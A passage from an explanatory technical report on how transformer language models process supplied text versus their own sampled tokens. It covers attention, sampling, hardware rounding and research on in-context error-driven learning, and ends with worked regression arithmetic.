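# Supplied text and self-generated tokens as prediction targets in transformers

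## What happens when a transformer reads text, and when it writes?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Most current chatbots and coding agents run on networks of this kind. The same network reads text that someone else supplied and writes text of its own. To write, it predicts the next piece, a small program draws one continuation from that prediction, and the result goes back into the network as input. A prediction can straightforwardly turn out wrong when compared with supplied text. It is much less clear what it would mean for a prediction to be wrong about text the model wrote, because that text was drawn from the prediction itself.

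### From tokens to a prediction

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates prediction with the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut to four words for simplicity, the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The prediction is all four probabilities together, and the network itself does not select a word.

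To predict the next token, the network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin 2025, transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*). Every position has its own column of layers, so a phrase of five tokens has five columns, and each column ends in a prediction of the token that follows its own.

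Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream: at any height in the column it is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

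new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output.

At the top of the column, a final matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token. In the textbook example the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum to give the four probabilities. The stream mostly represents the current token near the bottom of the column, but according to Jurafsky and Martin it usually represents the next token near the top.

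Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. The stream at the current position produces a query, and the streams at the current and earlier positions each produce a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the attention step adds to the current stream. A mask blocks later positions, so the column above "for" can draw only on "So", "long", "and", "thanks" and "for". A column therefore stays the same once computed. If the next word turns out to be "that", the network does not revise the prediction it made at "for", and the new word can affect only the column above "that" and those after it.

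Because old columns never change, the software can store their keys and values in memory (the key-value cache) and compute only the column for the newest token.

Later positions cannot read the finished prediction through attention. The stream at one position after a given layer feeds into the next layer at later positions, but the finished prediction is at the very top, with no layer above it. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that during generation, the prediction can reach the lower layers only through the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most about 17 bits. If the sampler picks "all", the .33 that the model gave to "the" is not passed on. (Their proposed architecture adds a second channel, absent from standard transformers, to carry the leading probabilities as well.)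 When the model reads supplied text, even the link through the chosen token is missing, because the next token does not depend on the prediction. In both cases, later positions can still read the stream a little below the top, where much of the prediction may already have formed.

### Surprise, entropy and temperature

The surprise of a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, "all" has a surprise of 0.8 nats, and "that", which had a probability of .08, has a surprise of 2.5 nats. A token with probability 1 would have a surprise of zero.

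Surprises also add up over a passage, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Suppose "all" comes next, with probability .44, and the model then gives "the" a probability of .77. The two words together have probability .44 × .77, or about .34, and their joint surprise is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 nats.

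Entropy belongs to the prediction and not to any particular token. It is the surprise the model should expect on average if the next token is a draw from its own prediction:

entropy = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. For the four-word prediction it comes to 1.2 nats. A model certain of the next word would have an entropy of zero, and one that spread its probability evenly over four words would have 1.4 nats, the maximum for a vocabulary of that size. Excess surprise is surprise minus entropy. For "that" it is about +1.3 nats, and for "all" about −0.4, since the likeliest word is less surprising than the average draw.

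Temperature is a setting on the sampler, the program that draws the token. The sampler divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from .44 to .59, and at 0.1 it reaches .95, so the sampler picks the top word nearly every time. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even, and at 10 those of the four words range only from .23 to .27. The sampler applies the temperature after the network has finished processing the position, so the scores at "for" stay the same. Temperature can affect the network only by changing which token is drawn and fed back in.

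### Training, reading and generation

Suppose first that "So long and thanks for all" is a line in a training document. The training program runs the network over the line, takes the prediction at "for" and calculates a loss, which is the surprise of the true next token: 0.8 nats for "all". It does the same at every position, averages the losses, and works out how to shift each weight in the network to lower the average. For the scores at "for", this calculation subtracts the outcome (1 for "all" and 0 for the other words) from the predicted probabilities, which leaves −.56 for "all" and +.33, +.15 and +.08 for the other three words. The update moves the scores in the opposite direction, so "all" becomes more likely in that context and the other three words less likely.

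Here the training program compares the prediction with the outcome after the network has completed its pass, and uses the result to adjust the weights. The network then receives "all" as its next input regardless of what it predicted, which is called teacher forcing. Pretraining, the long first stage on documents, works like this throughout. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) observes that a model at this stage never encounters the consequences of its own outputs. Later stages may use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own text and the training program rewards or penalises it.

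Now suppose that training is over and a user types "So long and thanks for all the fish" into a chat. The weights stay fixed. The network builds the same kind of column above each token, and the column above "for" again ends in a prediction of the next token, even though the prompt already contains that token, "all". The software doesn't calculate a loss, and it needs only the prediction at the last position of the prompt to begin the reply.

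Jurafsky and Martin describe prompting as a kind of learning in which the weights stay fixed while the context and the activations, the numbers inside the columns, change. They also note that models tend to predict better the further they get into a prompt. More context makes the next word easier to predict, just as the tenth line of a recipe is easier to predict than the first. This would be true even for a system that never used its earlier predictions, so the improvement does not show that the network checks its predictions against the text and corrects itself.

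In the third situation, the user's text stops at "for" and the model has to continue. The column above "for" ends in the same four probabilities, and the sampler then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely token, here "all". Plain random sampling chooses "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. Other common methods exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. The software appends the chosen token to the text, the network builds a column for it, and the cycle repeats until the sampler chooses a token that marks the end.

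When the model writes, its weights stay fixed and no program calculates a loss, just as when it reads. The difference is where the token comes from. If the user types "that", the token does not depend on the model's prediction, although a good model will often have predicted it. When the model writes, a sampler chooses the token directly from the prediction, using a random number that the network does not receive.

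In practice, a transformer alternates between reading and writing. A chatbot reads a question, writes an answer and reads the user's reply. An agent that searches the web reads the results between stretches of its own writing. "Supplied text" is everything in the sequence that the model did not sample itself, including system prompts, documents, user messages and tool outputs. A "self-generated token" is one that the sampler drew from the model's prediction and fed back as input.

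### Two meanings of "prefill"

Engineers call the first stage of inference "prefill", which *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) defines as the computation of keys and values for the prompt. The model doesn't sample the prompt's tokens, since the request already specifies them, but it must still process them because later tokens need their keys and values. The whole prompt is available at once, so the hardware can process many positions in parallel. The decode stage that follows handles one token at a time, because each token must be sampled before the model can process it as input. The boundary between the stages falls at the first output token, which *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) counts as a product of prefill.

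People who write prompts and run experiments use "prefill" in a different sense. In Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, it means writing the opening of the model's answer, which the model then continues. For example, a user could put "So long and thanks for your" in the model's turn and let the model write the rest. The word "your" would then appear where the model's own words normally do, although the user chose it, not a sampler.

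Placing supplied text in the model's own turn is very useful to experimenters because it separates who produced a token from whose turn it appears in, which usually go together. To avoid ambiguity, this report calls such text a "prefilled response" and calls the processing of a prompt "prompt processing". Some commercial models no longer allow prefilled responses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a prefilled response can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and so can an attempt to set the temperature. Researchers who run open-weight models on their own machines control both.

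### Three things "error" can mean

The training program compares each prediction with the token that followed. After training, that program no longer runs, so the weights are fixed and no loss is computed. Does anything still compare the next token with the prediction, and does it matter whether the model or someone else produced the token? The answer depends partly on which of three meanings of "error" is used.

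An outside observer with access to the probabilities can calculate a loss for supplied text and self-generated tokens alike. The probability of .08 for "that", for example, gives a loss of 2.5 nats. The same calculation would work on a printed table of word frequencies. A high loss means that the prediction gave the token a low probability, but it doesn't show whether the mismatch had any effect inside the network.

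An error comparison, by contrast, is a process within the network whose result depends on the mismatch between an earlier prediction and the token that followed. To find one, a researcher has to look inside the network, because measuring the loss from outside cannot show whether one exists. Asvin G. and Lindsey report a candidate, an internal representation that tracks how unlikely the latest input token was under the model's earlier predictions and influences how spread out the next prediction is. People dispute whether such a process should be called surprise, but its existence is an empirical question.

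A false statement need not involve a mismatch between the model's prediction and the actual token. A model that has learned a popular misconception may give the wrong answer a probability of .95, sample it, and produce a falsehood with a surprise of only 0.05 nats. If the same model then reads the correct answer in a user's message, it will find that answer surprising. A surprising token also need not make a statement false, since "So long and thanks for that" has a fairly surprising last word and asserts nothing untrue. A model that flags a false sentence in its own output may therefore be using its knowledge of the subject, without access to what it predicted a moment earlier. Evidence that models can catch their own mistakes is thus not automatically evidence that they compare their predictions with the actual tokens.

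## Does the network compute anything different when the tokens are its own?

A standard transformer computes the same things from a sequence of tokens whether the model generated them or someone else supplied them. Suppose the model's turn in a chat contains the sentence "So long and thanks for that". The model may have written all of it, with the sampler drawing "that" at a probability of .08, or a developer may have typed it as a prefilled response. In both cases, the network receives the same tokens in the same order, with the same markers around them.

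### The identity argument

The argument involves comparing two runs of the same network over the same sequence, one where the sampler drew the tokens and one where a person typed them.

1. At the bottom of each column, the residual stream contains only the vector for that column's token and information about its position. Both runs have the same tokens in the same positions, so they start from the same streams.
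2. Each layer works out what to add to a stream from that stream and the streams at earlier positions, all at the same height. The weights are fixed and the calculation involves no chance. If the streams going into a layer are equal in the two runs, so are the streams coming out.
3. Applying step 2 to each layer in turn makes the streams equal at every height, and with them the keys, the values and the final predictions.
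4. An error comparison, if the network makes one, is part of this computation. It therefore takes place in both runs or in neither, and with the same result.

In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the key-value cache. Keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, and the next prediction depends on the streams "independent of how that state was produced". They had six models of up to 4 billion parameters generate 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, always taking the most likely token. Without a cache, the network must reprocess the whole text for each new token, so it handles its own earlier tokens just as it would a prompt. All six models produced the same tokens both ways.

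Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. Two prompts could produce the same state only if the weights fell in a set of measure zero, which random initialisation and gradient descent avoid with probability one. Billions of comparisons on six models found no such pair. The states and the exact text therefore determine each other, so the states can't contain a separate record of who chose the tokens.

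This argument rules out a network that compares its predictions with the tokens that follow in a supplied sentence, but doesn't do so when it has generated the same sentence in the same context. It doesn't show that networks make such comparisons at all. Anyone who thinks that only supplied text allows a genuine comparison has to base the distinction on where the token came from, since the processing is the same. The argument assumes that nobody interferes with the network's states, as experimenters do when they overwrite stored states without changing the text.

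### Rounding differences

On real hardware, processing a text as a prompt and generating it can give slightly different results. A chip may add the same numbers in one order when it processes a prompt in parallel and in another when it generates token by token. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in their last digits. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason a model's probabilities can shift even when the programs that generate and read the text are both correct and use the same low-level routines.

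Engineers who do reinforcement learning measure the gap because they often use one program to generate text and another to read it back and recalculate the probabilities. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) measured it in three Qwen models in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*. On average, a token's surprisal was 0.0004 to 0.0007 nats higher in the reading program than in the generating program, a tiny difference compared with the 2.5 nats of "that" in the example. Single tokens can differ much more. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences of almost 1 nat in the worst cases. In one example, a model that always took its most likely token wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". When the second program read the sentence back, the most likely token after "states" was a colon with a line break instead of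 "that".

These gaps disappear once engineers control the arithmetic. The same paper describes a generating program that shares its model code with the reading program and fixes the order of every addition, and the two then agree to the last bit. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, got there through precision instead. With 16-bit numbers, switching off the cache changed the chosen token at a rate of about 1%. With 32-bit numbers the rate was zero, over 600 examples on each of three models. (Their 16-bit result looks at odds with the identical tokens that Qasim and colleagues found, but the proof by Qasim and colleagues assumes that the operations run in the same order.)

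The rounding also depends on the computing schedule, not the source of the text. A novel fed through the network one token at a time would be rounded like generated text. If a chatbot's server discards its cache and processes the conversation again, the model's earlier replies are rounded like a prompt. The number of other requests on the chip can also alter the last digits. A network might conceivably have weights that respond to such patterns, but the patterns would reflect how the server had organised the work, not whether "that" fitted the prediction made at "for".

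### What the source can still change

Where the text came from can affect the network only by affecting which tokens it contains. That still leaves a good deal of room.

Users and the sampler produce different sequences. The sampler continues "So long and thanks for" with "that" 8% of the time, while a particular user might type it every time. Users also misspell words, paste in error logs and change the subject, so their text contains sequences that the model would seldom generate. The model usually assigns lower probability to users' tokens than to its own, and the size of the difference depends on the text and the sampling temperature.

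Role markers are tokens too, so they are part of the network's input. If a user types a sentence, the markers before it show that it belongs to the user's turn, and the network can process the words differently as a result. Style and persona can have the same effect, since a model may use certain phrases often or have a habitual way of opening an answer.

Models can therefore recognise their own writing even if the identity argument is correct. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct finished answers written by itself and by four other models, and its predictions had lower entropy on its own answers. The experimenters supplied all the answers, so whatever set the model's own apart must have been in the tokens. The network would have processed an identical answer from another model in the same way. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a model might recognise its own text by style, by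 the character traits of its usual persona, or by whether the text fits a cached intention. Each of these would depend on the text and the states the network computes from it.

### The sampler is outside the network

Some generative models take randomness as an input. An image-generating generative adversarial network, for instance, starts from a list of random numbers and turns it into a picture by a fixed calculation. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) points out that language models instead compute probabilities first and bring in randomness only at the end, when a program uses the probabilities to choose an output.

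One way to sample the token is to lay the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "all" covers 0 to .44, "the" runs to .77, "your" to .92 and "that" to 1. The sampler picks a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose stretch contains it, so .30 gives "all" and .95 gives "that". The column above "for" is complete before the sampler picks .95, so nothing in that column records that "that" was chosen. The choice first enters the network as the input token of the next column, just as a word typed by a user would.

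Greedy decoding always selects the top token in the prediction, so an observer who knew it was in use could read the next token from the residual stream. But the network has no input that indicates the decoding setting, so greedy decoding changes its computation less than it might seem to.

*Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) describes a design that brings sampling inside the network by giving it the random numbers as inputs. The network can then compute which token each number will select, and so predict several tokens in one pass. An ordinary network can't predict the next token until the current one has been sampled.

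Because sampling happens outside the network, a model also can't make a hidden random choice and act on it later. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit mathematically. In the paper's model of generation, each step can reread everything written so far, but it can pass on its own randomness only through an explicit memory, which a standard transformer lacks. One example, from Wu (2023), is writing a random number followed by its prime factors. An ordinary program can pick the factors first, store them and print their product. A model that must write the number first has no stored factors to copy, so it would have to factor the number it had just written.

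Janus, the pseudonymous writer of the 2022 essay *Simulators*, described generation in an Alignment Forum comment as repeatedly drawing an outcome from the prediction and updating the model as though that outcome "had been observed". In a transformer with fixed weights, the update is the new column computed for the sampled token. The network processes that token as an observation, though whether it should count as one is open to dispute.

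### Which predictions can a later position read?

An error comparison needs the new token and the earlier prediction in the same place. The token is available at the bottom of its own column. The finished prediction is at the top of the previous column, where attention cannot reach it. In a model with four layers, the column above "that" can read the column above "for" as follows:

```
Column above "for"                          Column above "that"

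after layer 4 (finished prediction) ---x    no layer left to read it
after layer 3 --------------------------->  layer 4
after layer 2 --------------------------->  layer 3
after layer 1 --------------------------->  layer 2
token vector  --------------------------->  layer 1
```

The stream is a running total, so what layer 2 writes at "for" is still there after layer 3. Layers 3 and 4 at "that" can both use it, but layers 1 and 2 cannot. Passing information through intermediate positions doesn't get around this limit, because each time attention carries it to a later position, it also moves up a layer. Layers 1 to 4 therefore cannot use what layer 4 writes at "for" at any later position, even a hundred tokens on.

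Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) described this constraint early on, in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. The constraint can cause a model to answer incorrectly. Tirosh and colleagues cite work by Biran and colleagues (2024) on two-step questions, where the model sometimes completes the first step in such a late layer that too few layers remain for the second. Copying the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures.

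An error comparison could still use an unfinished prediction from the middle layers. Suppose an observer reads a prediction off the residual stream at "for" before the first layer and after each of the four layers, and the surprise of "that" under these predictions is 9, 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 nats. Layer 3 at "that" could use the 4-nat prediction and layer 4 could use the 3-nat prediction, but neither could use the final one.

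Such a version is rougher for some words than for others. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) made readings of this kind in ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, using a learned translation for each layer. They tracked how the surprise of the actual next word changed from layer to layer. The midpoint of the change, weighted by its size, typically lay between 38% and 50% of the way up the network, depending on the model. But for 60% to 89% of words, the change was 90% complete only in the top fifth of the layers. A comparison in the middle of the network would thus have a fair amount of information about the prediction but would miss late revisions. The network's own attention may also pick up less than an outside observer can extract with these readings.

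Alternatively, the network could work out the prediction again. The column above "that" can attend to "So long and thanks for", the same words that the column above "for" used. Its lower layers could estimate what was likely to follow those words, and its upper layers could check "that" against the estimate. This second estimate would have to use fewer layers than the first, because the full prediction took all four and the check needs some of them. A network could also combine the two methods.

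Asvin G. and Lindsey's possible example of an error comparison is consistent with either route. They grouped the states at layer 21 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.1-70B by how surprising the latest token had been, and the group averages formed an ordered curve. If a comparison produced that curve, it happened in roughly the first quarter of the network, and any prediction it used from the previous position was at an early stage. However, rare words tend to be surprising in any context, so a representation of word frequency could explain part of the curve.

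Some networks lack the timing constraint, and the identity argument fails in some of these. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a network that adds the final state at each position to the input at the next. The model built by Tirosh and colleagues feeds back its leading probabilities, so its bottom layer at "that" would receive both the word and most of the prediction it came from. To process a prompt quickly, this model can take all the tokens in one parallel pass, with a learned vector in place of the missing probabilities. The same sentence then leaves different states depending on whether the model has just generated it or received it in a prompt. If the software instead processed the prompt one token at a time and fed back the probabilities at each step, the states would be the same.

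## How can a later token serve as the target of an earlier prediction?

A column could recompute a prediction from the previous token and check its own token against it. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how a transformer could do this. (A mesa-optimiser is an optimisation process that training produces inside a model.) On this account, early layers copy each token into the column of the token that follows it. Later attention layers treat each pair as an input and its target, and fit a small predictive model to all the pairs so far. The network uses this small model, which exists only in the activations, to predict the next token.

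### The small model and its loss

The networks in this work read sequences of vectors instead of words. To make a sequence, the experimenters start with a random vector and repeatedly multiply it by a matrix, adding a little noise each time. Every sequence has a new random matrix, so a network can't memorise the matrix in training and has to infer it from the sequence. The network's prediction is a single vector, not a list of probabilities, and its error is the difference between that vector and the next one in the sequence.

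Write sₜ for the token at position t and Φ for the small model's current guess at the matrix. The small model predicts that the next token will be Φsₜ. Its loss at position t is

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²,

where the sum runs over i from 1 to t − 1 and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Every token after the first appears in this sum as a target, with the token before it as the input. No program calculates this loss, unlike the training loss. If it plays any part after training, it does so because the network's layers behave as though they were reducing it.

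Proposition 1 of the paper shows that a single attention layer can reduce it by one step of gradient descent. Suppose the stream at each position has three slots:

[Φ₀sₜ, sₜ, sₜ₋₁].

The first slot holds an initial prediction from a starting model Φ₀, the second holds the token, and the third holds the token before it. The proposition gives weights with which one attention head changes the first slot to

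(Φ₀ − η∇Lₜ(Φ₀)) sₜ

and leaves the other two alone. Here ∇Lₜ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. The first slot now holds the prediction of a slightly better model. The proof applies to linear attention, a simplified form that uses the match between query and key directly as a weight, without a softmax.

The head works as follows. The current position's query is its own token, sₜ. At each position i up to the current one, the key is the preceding token, sᵢ₋₁, and the value is

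η (sᵢ − Φ₀sᵢ₋₁).

The bracketed term is the prediction error, the actual token minus what the starting model predicted from the token before it. At the current position, the head adds up these errors, giving the most weight to those that followed a token similar to the current one. If the starting model's prediction was too low after a similar token, the head raises the current prediction.

The column at position i calculates the prediction inside the bracket by applying Φ₀, which is built into the value weights, to its own copy of the preceding token. It therefore doesn't need the previous column's finished prediction, which later positions can't read. But the head then measures the error of the starting model, whose prediction may differ a lot from the one the network actually gave at that point. If Φ₀ is zero, the subtraction removes nothing, and the head stores each token together with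 its predecessor.

Much of this mathematics comes from an earlier paper, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), which proved that one linear attention layer can take a gradient step on a regression problem. The experimenters in that paper had already joined each input to its answer in a single token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms*, each token in the sequence is the target for the token before it and then the input for predicting the token after it.

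A single gradient step fits a model only crudely, and stacking several copies of the layer gives a biased and probably slow version of repeated gradient descent. Proposition 2 describes a better use of depth, in which several attention layers rescale the inputs before one gradient step. The result is close to the ridge regression solution, which minimizes Lₜ(Φ) plus a penalty that grows with the size of Φ, and the approximation improves with every layer.

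### Do trained networks bind tokens into pairs?

An ordinary transformer starts with only the current token, not three slots, so if the theory is right, training should cause the early layers to copy in the preceding token. von Oswald and colleagues used linear probes to look for this copying, which they call token binding. A linear probe is a simple readout trained to reconstruct some quantity from a network's activations. A probe could recover token 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50, but it did much worse on tokens further back. In a second task, the experimenters hid part of the system's state, so one token was no longer enough to predict the next. There the probes could recover tokens 46 to 49, which fits the theory because the small model would need several past tokens as its input.

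The attention pattern is consistent with the probe results. In a network with seven attention layers, the first layer attended almost only to the current token and the one before it, on average over 2,048 sequences. Researchers already knew this pattern from language models, where it is the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it.

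The evidence for the fitting stage is strongest in the simplest networks. When the experimenters trained a single layer of linear attention on inputs in which the current and previous tokens were already joined, its weights almost exactly matched those in Proposition 1. The evidence from full transformers is less direct. As the sequence got longer, the errors of a 3-layer and a 7-layer network fell in almost the same way as those of 3 and 7 steps of the algorithm in Proposition 2. This close match is impressive because the experimenters had tuned the algorithm to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the networks. But the networks could still work quite differently from the algorithm while making equally large errors.

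One of the networks' failures may be better evidence than their successes that they pair each token with the one before it. After training, the experimenters gave the networks a different kind of sequence, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, in which each y depended on the x just before it but each x was random. A network that pairs every token with its predecessor will also treat x₂ as the target for y₁. With n examples, this adds n − 1 meaningless pairs to the small model's data. The networks' predictions got worse over the first few examples before they improved, as did those of an ordinary least-squares fit to the same overlapping pairs. Performance improved when the experimenters put a specially trained separator token between examples.

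These were small networks, and von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are far from language, which has discrete tokens and a deep hierarchical structure. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that later layers use it. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites some evidence against the whole line of explanation. In the experiments it cites, transformers trained to do least-squares regression from examples in the prompt failed when the distribution of prompts changed, although a real least-squares algorithm would have kept working. The networks' behaviour varied with features of their training data, so at least some networks that appear to fit a model may be relying on a shortcut that works only on familiar problems.

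### Evidence from language models

An online discussion earlier in 2023 had arrived at a similar idea for language models. Blaine's LessWrong post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* criticised *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, mainly because its best results relied on linear attention. With the softmax that real models use, the trained layer no longer matched gradient descent. A commenter then proposed that a language model might make an internal prediction at every point in its prompt and compare each one with the token that came next. Attention would carry the errors forward and adjust later predictions.

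In Blaine's sketch of the proposal, the first layer predicts each next token from the current one, and every later layer finds the errors and updates all positions to correct them. This is very close to Proposition 1, including the rough starting prediction. But Blaine wrote that "we have no idea if GPT works like this" and admitted to not having checked whether GPT contains circuits of this form.

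Researchers have since found one part of this mechanism. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that the first layer of a transformer language model sharply rotates the residual stream away from the current token and towards a prediction of the next. Proposition 1 puts a rough prediction of this kind, based mostly on the current token, in the first slot. The rotation doesn't show that any later layer subtracts that prediction from the token that follows.

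Predictions that improve from layer to layer are not enough to show that such a process is taking place. As Blaine pointed out in the same discussion, each layer builds on the one below, so predictions read off at each layer should improve with depth in any network that works. In an image classifier, for example, the layers that detect faces predict the answer better than the layers that detect lines, but this doesn't show that the classifier is repeatedly correcting an error. The same objection applies to one of the results in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms*, where probes for the next token became more accurate with depth.

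A behavioural test avoids this problem. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, borrowed one from research on human speech. English speakers can say "gave the judge a book" or "gave a book to the judge", and after hearing one form they become more likely to use it. The shift is larger when the form is unusual for the verb. Many psychologists explain this as listeners adjusting their expectations in proportion to their error. Zhou and colleagues tested 92,400 pairs of such sentences, using 22 verbs, and measured how the first sentence in each pair changed the probability of the second.

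All the models became more likely to repeat the first sentence's form. In GPT-2, the size of the shift didn't depend on how unusual that form was for the verb. In Llama 2 it did to some extent. In the largest model, a version of GPT-3, the dependence was clear for both forms, but only when the sentences used pronouns, as in "gave her a book". Without pronouns, the estimates were in the same direction in the larger models, but the confidence intervals included zero.

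The paper concludes that these models compute an error signal as they process text. That is a reasonable inference about the larger models, but it depends on the psychologists' argument that only an error-driven process can produce the effect. The experiment also can't show where in the network the comparison happens or what form it takes.

In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) examined the internal states of Llama models. They recorded the state at a verb after the model had read several sentences of one form, and averaged such states into a steering vector. They then added this vector to the model's state at the verb in a new sentence with no context. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, vectors from layer 15 onwards made the model favour the form in the sentences used to build the vector. The vectors also contained something like an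 error, a direction that tracked the difference between the form the verb usually takes and the form it had taken. When they edited the vectors along this direction, again from layer 15 onwards, the model's preferences shifted by graded amounts, as expected if the process is error-driven.

Without the edits, though, the vectors produced the opposite of the effect seen with unusual sentences. Verbs that usually take a form pushed the model towards that form more strongly. So the error-like information was present and could influence the output, but adding it to the state wasn't enough to produce error-driven learning. Zhou and colleagues caution that their error variable partly reflects which form the model had read. They also looked only at the verb, and say the relevant signal may arise later in the sentence.

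The best causal evidence comes from a game in which Llama 3 70B chose left or right twice and then received a reward. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) compared the model's activations during this game with the temporal-difference error from a standard learning algorithm, which is the reward just received, plus the estimated value of the new situation, minus the earlier estimate. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, and found a feature in layer 34 of 80 that correlated with the error at r = 0.58. The feature's activation jumped when the experimenters changed the rewards halfway through a game. Switching the feature off made the model play worse, while switching off the feature that correlated least with the error left the model's play just as consistent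 with the learning algorithm.

Another of their tasks had no rewards. The model read a sequence of 401 names, produced by a random walk around a network of linked points, and predicted each next name. Its accuracy reached its maximum after about 100 steps. Features again correlated with temporal-difference errors, this time in predicting which points the walk would visit. This task is much closer to ordinary next-token prediction, but the target was again a running estimate of future visits, not simply the next token.

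In all these experiments, the targets were supplied text. Llama sampled most of its own moves in the game, but the game supplied the rewards and the new situations that could contradict its estimates. The results therefore make it plausible that language models carry out error comparisons when they read. We have to infer from the mechanism what such a process would do with a token the model had generated.

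### When does the model's own output count as an error?

The following example is this report's own derivation. It uses gradient descent and ridge regression, which both have some support as descriptions of small transformers. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of the subject, describes work by Akyürek and colleagues in which transformers trained on regression produced outputs close to those of each method.

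To keep the arithmetic simple, let each token be a single number, so that Φ is also a single number, the coefficient. The starting coefficient is 0 and the step size is 0.5. The network reads 1 and then 0.8, which gives one pair, with 1 as the input and 0.8 as the target. One gradient step gives

coefficient = 0 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0 × 1) × 1 = 0.4,

and the prediction for the third token is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

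Now compare two ways the sequence could continue. In the first, the network generates: the software feeds 0.32 back as the third token. In the second, someone supplies 0.64, which is what would follow if the true coefficient were 0.8. Either way the sequence now has a second pair, with 0.8 as the input. The layer in Proposition 1 doesn't continue from 0.4. It takes a single step from 0 over both pairs:

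- after its own 0.32: 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.8) = 0.528
- after a supplied 0.64: 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.8) = 0.656

So the coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.528 even though the third token was exactly what the network had predicted.

An exact ridge fit with a penalty of 1 behaves differently. Its coefficient is the sum of input times target, divided by the sum of squared inputs plus 1. After the first pair this is 0.8 / 2, which is again 0.4, so the ridge fit also predicts 0.32. With the second pair included, it becomes

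- after its own 0.32: (0.8 + 0.256) / 2.64 = 0.4
- after a supplied 0.64: (0.8 + 0.512) / 2.64 = 0.497

The ridge fit doesn't change when its own prediction is added as a training pair. The coefficient 0.4 already minimised the loss on the first pair. The new pair adds the squared difference between 0.32 and 0.8 times the coefficient, which is zero at 0.4, the lowest it can be. Since 0.4 minimises both parts of the new loss, it minimises their sum.

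It would be easy to conclude that exact fitting makes the difference, but a third method shows otherwise. von Oswald and colleagues contrast their mechanism with Delta-Net, a design by Schlag and colleagues that takes one gradient step for each new token, starting from wherever the last step ended. With the same step size it also reaches 0.4 after the first pair. It is no more exact than the layer in Proposition 1, yet it too stays at 0.4 after its own 0.32. Writing x for the third token, the change in the coefficient under each method is:

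| Method | Coefficient after 1, 0.8 | Change on receiving x | After its own 0.32 | After a supplied 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the start, over all pairs | 0.4 | 0.4 × (x − 0) | 0.528 | 0.656 |
| One step per token, from the current model | 0.4 | 0.4 × (x − 0.32) | 0.4 | 0.528 |
| Exact ridge fit | 0.4 | 0.303 × (x − 0.32) | 0.4 | 0.497 |

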